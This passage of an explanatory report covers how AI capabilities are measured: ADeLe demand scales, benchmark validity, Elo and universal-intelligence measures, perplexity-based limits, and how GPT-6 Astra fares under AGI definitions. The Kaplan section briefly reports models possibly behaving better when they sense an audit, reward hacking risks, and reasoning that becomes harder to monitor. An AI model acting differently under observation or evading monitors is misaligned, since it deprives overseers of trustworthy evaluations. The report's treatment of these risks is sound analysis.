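| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Predictions from demand levels are no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they are more accurate on new ones. Their estimated probabilities are off by an average of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the language model. Once the questions have ratings, training with demand levels takes about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

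The advantage of demand levels is smallest where it would matter most for current systems, in predicting o1's results on new benchmarks. Demand levels score 0.826 for GPT-4o on these benchmarks but only 0.710 for o1, barely ahead of the trained language model's 0.704. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover.

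Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct predictions.

Other researchers have already reused the ratings. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took their information about the abilities each question required from ADeLe's rubrics when they tested whether propensities help predict a model's answers.

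### Benchmarks that miss their target

Demand profiles can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. They call it specific if its average demand is below 2 for every ability it is not meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

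| Benchmark | What its designers meant to measure | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Finding details in a text |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analysis | How unfamiliar the questions are |

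A model could therefore improve on the Civil Service Examination by learning more facts, and its developer might report this as better reasoning.

The researchers chose the two cut-offs themselves. A benchmark can also fail the sensitivity test for an ability that it does test. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, is not sensitive to knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, presumably because nearly all its problems require a lot of that knowledge, so the demands vary too little. Such a benchmark tests mathematical knowledge, but it can't distinguish a beginner from a good undergraduate, since both would fail most of it.

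### Matching AI systems to work

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used the same approach to judge which AI systems suit which kinds of work. Three of the researchers had also worked on ADeLe. The team wrote 18 new rubrics for abilities that employers usually take for granted in people, such as remembering events, planning, and knowing that objects still exist when out of sight. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used the rubrics to rate 19,535 benchmark questions. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings hardly agreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They estimated ability profiles for three Google systems and three OpenAI systems.

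The information about work came from 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. The scores are logarithms of the underlying abilities. Like the AGI Score, this average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The formula can emphasize weak abilities more, but moderate changes of this kind had little effect on the six systems' ranking.

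All the systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weaker at reasoning about objects and what people can do with them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out in planning, scoring 4.25 against the next system's 2.37. It was also the most suitable system for all 18 activities. Employees gave a lot of weight to planning, memory and language in almost every activity, so the ranking rarely changed from one activity to another. When the researchers also considered how important each activity was to people's jobs, research, administration and data analysis ranked as the best candidates for AI.

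Prunty and colleagues present these scores as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a forecast of success. Employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work required. Language may be the most important ability for both a receptionist and a diplomat, but the diplomat needs more of it. The researchers tested the models without the harnesses that companies often add, and a harness that keeps track of objects or plans could make up for some of the models' weaknesses. They did not check the scores against how well the systems performed real work.

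### Equal steps

On Zhou and colleagues' scales, zero means no demand and the levels are meant to be equally spaced, so that a level-6 demand is twice a level-3 demand. In Stevens's terms, this is a ratio scale, which would support much stronger statements than an ordinary capability ladder.

Under the rule of thumb, equal steps have the same meaning because each level makes people who can answer ten times rarer. Calling level 6 twice as demanding as level 3 is therefore misleading. One would need about 1,000 people to be confident of finding someone who could answer a level-3 question, and about a million, or a thousand times as many, for a level-6 question.

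The researchers also suggest that doubling a demand halves the log-odds of success, but the curves they fit do not generally behave this way. For example, if a model has an ability of 4 and its log-odds fall by 1 with each level of demand, they are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so neither doubling halves them.

The researchers also did not test the levels on samples of people. They based the spacing on education statistics and their own judgement, and say that future work could calibrate it. They add that researchers commonly treat scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales, but this convention is not evidence that the steps are equal. Prunty and colleagues are more cautious. Their model assumes regular spacing, but they do not claim that a level corresponds to a fixed share of the population, or that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another.

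The accurate predictions are good evidence that the levels are in the right order, but they do not show how the levels are spaced. A random forest uses only whether a demand is above or below some cut-off, so renumbering the six levels as 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100 would leave its predictions unchanged. The spacing matters when comparing ability scores, because an ability of 4.3 in logic is almost equal to one of 4.2 in forming concepts only if the two scales are spaced in the same way.

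### Separate abilities

Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if people can think of many tasks that require a high level of one but not the other, even if the two vary together in people or in current AI. Most pairs of demands in ADeLe have low or moderate correlations, but two pairs correlate above 0.8, and both involve forming new concepts.

Even if the abilities are distinct, a score may not isolate one of them. The filter removes questions on which another demand is higher, but keeps those on which another demand is equally high. Suppose a model knows plenty of science but is poor at logic, and its poor logic makes it fail a question rated level 4 for both. The failure lowers its science score as well as its logic score.

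Prunty and colleagues merged abilities for a similar reason. Hard questions tend to require many abilities at once, so it is difficult to tell from the results which one a system lacks. They also tried their method on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. By analysing each system separately, they recovered its relative strengths and weaknesses well but learned almost nothing about its overall level. To compare levels, they had to estimate a common baseline from all the systems together. This brings back some of the dependence on other systems that ADeLe was meant to avoid, although ADeLe's simpler curves do not need such a baseline.

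It is also unclear how many scales prediction requires. Zhou and colleagues report in their preprint that six dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, but in the *Nature* version they say that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

The ADeLe researchers argue against choosing scales to fit current models. Before 2025, when few models reasoned at length, separate scales for reasoning might have added little information, but without them the researchers could not have detected the improvement that followed. That is a good reason to keep all 18 scales, but it does not show that each of a model's 18 scores can be trusted on its own.

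### A language model as annotator

Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating a sample of 50 questions for each ability. Three of them rated each question, and they then discussed their larger disagreements to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

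These figures are less impressive than they sound. The index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by one level would score 0.83. The results therefore rule out large disagreements but not frequent disagreements of one level, which is the difference between a high-school question and an undergraduate one.

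GPT-4o also had several roles. It rated the questions, helped to remove bad ones, was one of two models that marked the answers, and was one of the 15 models under test. Its own results were the easiest to predict, even for the two methods that did not use its ratings, so those ratings can't be the whole explanation. The choice of questions may have contributed, since the researchers removed about 12% of them when the two markers did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

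Prunty and colleagues consider whether it is circular to have one language model judge how hard questions are for others. They reply that the annotator only applies a rubric, which contains the judgement of human experts. An annotator may recognise a graduate-level question without being able to answer it, but judging difficulty is harder when it depends on seeing a trick. The annotator, GPT-4o, solved only 34% of the OmniMath problems, so it may have misjudged the difficulty of some of those it failed to solve. The human raters had the same trouble with questions outside their expertise.

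A question's ADeLe difficulty doesn't depend on which systems took the test, but it depends somewhat on which system rated the question. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o (0.83), and its ratings led to similarly good predictions. A much smaller Llama model agreed less (0.74), and its ratings led to moderately worse predictions. In Prunty and colleagues' study, the rank correlations between the two annotators ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 across the 16 abilities they kept. Comparisons between systems are therefore safest when the same annotator rated all the questions.

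### Above level 5

The best models of the 15 answered some level-5 questions correctly, and some of their ability scores are extrapolated above 5. To extend the curve past the last level, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight in the fit.

If a stronger system answers every question correctly, a steep curve that reaches 50% at level 7 fits its results about as well as one that reaches 50% at level 15, so its ability could be 7 or 15. The leading systems of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, and the first version of ADeLe probably no longer separates them on many of its scales.

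The maximum demand levels are even lower for Prunty and colleagues' questions, none of which reaches level 5 on any of the eight merged scales. This is partly because averaging several ratings pulls down the highest ones. Yet five of the six systems scored about 6 for factual memory, well above the level any question demanded.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of hard questions. In the preprint, they propose keeping the current rubrics and adding a second set, running from 5 to 10+, for questions already rated 5+. New questions could come from very hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Older systems would fail most of these questions, so their existing scores should hardly change.

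This would extend the scales, but not indefinitely. By the rule of thumb, only about eight people in the world could answer a level-10 question, and probably nobody could answer one at level 11. Above that point, the number of people who can answer no longer distinguishes one level from the next.

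## How to rank systems above human ability

The rule of thumb behind ADeLe's levels stops working once a question is too hard for anyone alive. Percentiles have a similar limit, because any system that outperforms everyone in the reference group is at the top of the scale, however large its lead. Two systems at Level 5 of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which requires a system to outperform all people, may therefore differ enormously in ability.

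### Rating systems against each other

Chess programs have been beating the best human players for about two decades, and enthusiasts still rank them. They use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which depend only on the results of games. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

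A player who does better than expected gains points, and one who does worse loses them.

The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Suppose two programs have ratings of 3400 and 3600 on the same scale. They should score 95% and 98% against Carlsen at his peak, so games against him would barely separate them. The stronger program should score 76% against the weaker one.

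Elo ratings show how far apart systems are as well as their order, since each additional 400 points multiplies a system's odds of winning by ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the same principle, and neither scale is capped at human level.

The task can still impose a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so they end up with equal ratings however much they differ at other games. Outside games, someone also has to judge the result. Judging is easy for a proof that a computer can check, even if no person could have written it, but much harder for advice on economic policy, because experts may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a good one.

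### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

An Elo rating covers a single game, whereas Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three kinds: speed superintelligence (a mind like a person's but much faster), collective superintelligence (many lesser minds combined) and quality superintelligence (a mind vastly smarter than any person's).

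An unsolved problem in mathematics can show the difference between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Suppose the proof is a chain of steps that would take a good mathematician a century. A mind that works a thousand times as fast could finish it in about five weeks. A collective of a thousand mathematicians working at normal speed would gain little, because nobody can start a step before the previous one is complete. If the proof instead consists of thousands of separate cases, the collective can divide them up and also finish quickly. But if it depends on a concept that no human mind could form, only the quality superintelligence is likely to find the proof.

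Which system does best therefore depends on the problem, so the three are kinds of system rather than levels. Bostrom thought there might be no definite ordering of what they could do directly, although a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that the others could not. He also argued that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

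In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does not mention people at all. It gives a system *π* the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. An environment is a task or world that responds to the system's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the system can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. A system must therefore do well across a wide range of environments, especially simple ones,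 to get a high score.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because finding *K*(*μ*) requires knowing whether any shorter program also produces the environment. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them.

The score also depends on a reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. In one language, the shortest programs take 3 bits for the maze and 5 bits for the card game, and in another the lengths are swapped. A system that earns full reward in the maze and none in the card game scores 1/8 with the first language and 1/32 with the second. A system with the opposite strengths scores 1/32 with the first and 1/8 with the second, so changing the language reverses their ranking.

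The shortest programs for an environment in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. But a difference of only 10 bits changes the environment's weight about a thousandfold. The ranking of two systems is guaranteed not to depend on the language only if one system earns at least as much reward as the other in every environment.

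Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence, not to score real systems. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is at the top because it achieves the highest possible score by definition. AIXI is a learning method, so they say it should be compared with a language model's design and training method, not with a trained model. They also consider restricting the sum to tasks of present or future human interest. That would bring the measure closer to what people care about, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

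### A standard based on whole research fields

For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the median person, and ASI as AI that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the ASI standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Bostrom's collective superintelligence could qualify, since an ASI could consist of millions of copies working together. AlphaFold would not qualify because it is superhuman in only one field.

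The researchers fix the date because the standard would otherwise rise as people acquired better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could match any superintelligence by building one and having it do the work. The researchers also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance would barely change if a large group of people were added to it. They rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, since AI may greatly increase what people can contribute.

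Nobody can run the experiment with the experts of 2010. Testers could instead compare a system with what a research field achieved between 2010 and 2020, but they would need a system trained only on older text, because recent text may include the results. Even then, they could not use the definition to rank two systems that both passed.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI made a more practical proposal. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and set safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as a measure for their proposed limits on superintelligence.

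Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and their geometric mean is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, or 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 in this example. A lower loss means better prediction.

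Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence gained by training better predictors. 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and may give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

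*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity on a fixed set of material from OpenAI's own codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November scored 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but in nearly a year and a half at the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby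 Ord worries that the change of pace is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 each and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but companies would still need to use the same test text.

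Perplexity also has no point that corresponds to human ability, although Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they do not say where that limit should be or who would enforce it.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

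The table compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, using 机器之心's figures. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data.

| Model | Loss (company's own data) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
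| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Differences in loss are also an unreliable measure of differences in capability. The index rose by nearly the same amount from Fable 5 to 5.1 as from 5.1 to 5.2, but loss fell several times as far from 5.1 to 5.2.

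The second objection is that developers could easily inflate a model's loss to stay within a limit, for example by changing the final phase of pretraining or adding a different training objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting the results.

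Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. That could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. Misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may simply have behaved better for the auditors.

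Models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

The first objection is the best supported, since both companies' figures show the problem. But it is mainly an objection to using loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would also keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

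Both companies' figures are still more informative than the computing power used in training, which several laws use to decide which models to regulate. An Anthropic co-founder quoted by 机器之心 says most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

### Order, distance and present use

| Proposal | Does it give an order? | Does it give distances? | Can people apply it today? |
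|---|---|---|---|
| Elo ratings | Yes, among systems that compete | Yes, in odds of winning | Yes, where contests have clear results |
| Bostrom's three kinds | No | No | Only to describe systems |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Yes, for a fixed reference machine | Yes, in weighted reward | No, except through rough approximations |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | ASI ranks above AGI, but two ASIs are unranked | No | Mainly to rule systems out |
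| Perplexity | Yes, for pretrained models on the same text and token scheme | Yes, in prediction but not in capability | Yes, most easily within one company |

Of these, only Elo ratings can already measure how far a system is above people, but they become imprecise when the gap is large. Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score the equivalent of one draw in about 31 games against the program rated 3,600. One lucky draw in a short match could therefore change the estimated gap by hundreds of points.

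## One system under many schemes: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived or was arriving, and both pointed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That makes Astra a useful case for comparing the schemes. The same published test results lead to different verdicts under different schemes, and to no verdict under some.

### The claims

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He had been vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with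 OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

His colleagues gave other answers. About a week before the launch, Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. According to Huxiu, the three executives gave their answers within ten days.

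Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot (2026) reports that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

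The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, examined both men's claims a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### What Astra scored

Five published results matter most for classifying Astra.

| Test | What it asks a system to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
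| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 62.7% in the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer using ordinary programs | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |

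ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of how efficiently AI learns. Its games are abstract and turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game reacts, guess the goal and plan a route to it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This standard is stricter than it sounds because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

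With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more trial and error than people, even after they could solve the games.

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

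The other four results are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best score at any reasoning setting. The OSWorld figure covers only tasks that work offline and includes partial credit. For these four tests, the announcement compares Astra with other AI systems but not with people, so the scores are of limited use for placing it on a ladder. For example, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double its predecessor's 18.1%, but a typical office worker might score higher or lower.

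Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 outscored Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 65.0% to 57.2% with tools. If Astra's scores qualify it as an AGI, Fable 5.1 may qualify equally well.

### Astra's place in five schemes

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the results above and from what each scheme requires. They are not published ratings.

| Scheme | Verdict the evidence supports | Missing measurement |
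|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | A comparison with workers across most economically valuable work |
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI undecided | Percentiles among skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 4 (Innovators), at least in mathematics | Any trial in which Astra does the work of an organisation |
| AGI Score | No score, but probably below 100% | Grades for the ten components, especially memory storage |
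| Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework | No verdict | Private tests of ten faculties, and a sample of adults who take the same tests |

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system has to do better than people, not just match them. The definition doesn't exclude physical work, so nursing and building would count, but Astra's scores cover only computer-based tasks. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

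ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence in Astra's favour on the Levels of AGI, because Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential to generality. They would normally compare a system with skilled adults, but nobody has practised a brand-new game, so members of the public are a reasonable substitute. Astra's performance with the adapter looks Competent or better. But a Competent AGI has to reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, and the other four results lack human percentiles.

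Astra ranks highest on OpenAI's own ladder, because that ladder's definitions are the easiest to meet. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, and before that it had stood at 246 for more than a decade. This clearly meets OpenAI's one-line description of level 4, which is aiding invention. Astra also appears to meet the stricter version of level 3, which requires acting for a user over several days. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access, found that it could work on one job for days, according to Huxiu.

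The main uncertainty in Astra's AGI Score is memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier context. Graders might disagree about whether these notes count as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that such questions are details, and that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to them. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, holds that it matters whether a system has memory or a workaround for lacking it.

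Several organisations published verdicts on Astra, using their own standards. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. AGI Society gives no overall verdict, since researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It compares Astra with many proposed tests, some of which nobody has yet tried on it. For Turing's imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

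In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester did call Astra AGI, placing it at the first of four stages the firm had set out in August 2025. Forrester calls this stage "competent AGI", but it requires only that a system act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, a much lower standard than that of Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI. Forrester could therefore call Astra a "competent AGI" and Google DeepMind could call it an Emerging AGI without disagreeing about what it can do.

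### Where the verdicts part

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a way to trace such conflicts. It first identifies what each definition of AGI leaves unstated, such as which people and tasks it covers and what access and effort the test allows. It then scores the definition on five criteria for how well it can settle public claims. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, who can check it from outside and who may revise it.

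The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might score them differently.

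Astra changes the verdict on learning efficiency more than the others. The case against AGI on those grounds included a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC test, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.0% on that test, though under different conditions, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are even stronger evidence. Anyone who uses this kind of definition to argue against AGI now has to point to the limits of the test rather than to low scores. The economic verdict has hardly changed, because none of Astra's main results measures whether it can replace workers.

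The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining conflict. Astra is close to perfect on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but earns only about half marks on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. The Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) attributes the difference to the kind of task. Astra does best where the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, and still fails often in long workflows with vague goals.

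Critics also choose tasks. Gary Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, replied to Huang by citing ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed. A system would need to complete at least eight. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but a few such failures would not stop Astra from being a Competent AGI.

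The choice of human comparison group matters more for office work than for ARC-AGI-3, where nobody is an expert. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench could put it ahead of the median adult, who may never have used the software, but behind the median office worker. The charter refers only to "humans" and doesn't specify which group to use.

Judging Astra as a whole system rather than as a model raises its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. 吴 regards the 62.7% it scored in the standard harness as closer to the ability of the model alone, and the 99.9% it scored with the adapter as that of an optimised system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also gives a fair comparison between companies. There is also a good argument for using the adapter, since a person playing one of these games keeps their train of thought from one move to the next, while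 the standard harness makes Astra rely on its notes. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, which favours the higher score.

Tools can also make a comparison with people less fair. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. ARC Prize's human players had no such tools, so the foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

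Astra's potential and its everyday use differ most in cybersecurity. Without its safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's public version refuses to write such attacks. Morris and colleagues judge potential, so they would count the ability. Under an economic definition, the answer depends on whether "outperform" means that a system can do most valuable work or that employers already use it for that work, in which case AGI could arrive years after the model that made it possible.

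OpenAI wrote the charter, can revise it and sells Astra, and no outside body now has to confirm its judgement on AGI. Nvidia profits when AI companies buy more chips, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that such an interest does not make a claim false, but makes the claimant a poor judge for the public. ARC Prize comes closest to an outside check, since it ran its own tests and published both scores. But it can certify only success at its games, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

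The AGI Society warns against counting other systems' results towards Astra's level. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra formalised and checked the proof, but a more capable model had produced it, so the result shows what OpenAI's technology can do rather than what level Astra has reached.

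### What Microsoft stood to lose

Until April 2026, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if AGI had been declared. When it invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would sell products based on OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would no longer apply. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to make this arrangement workable.

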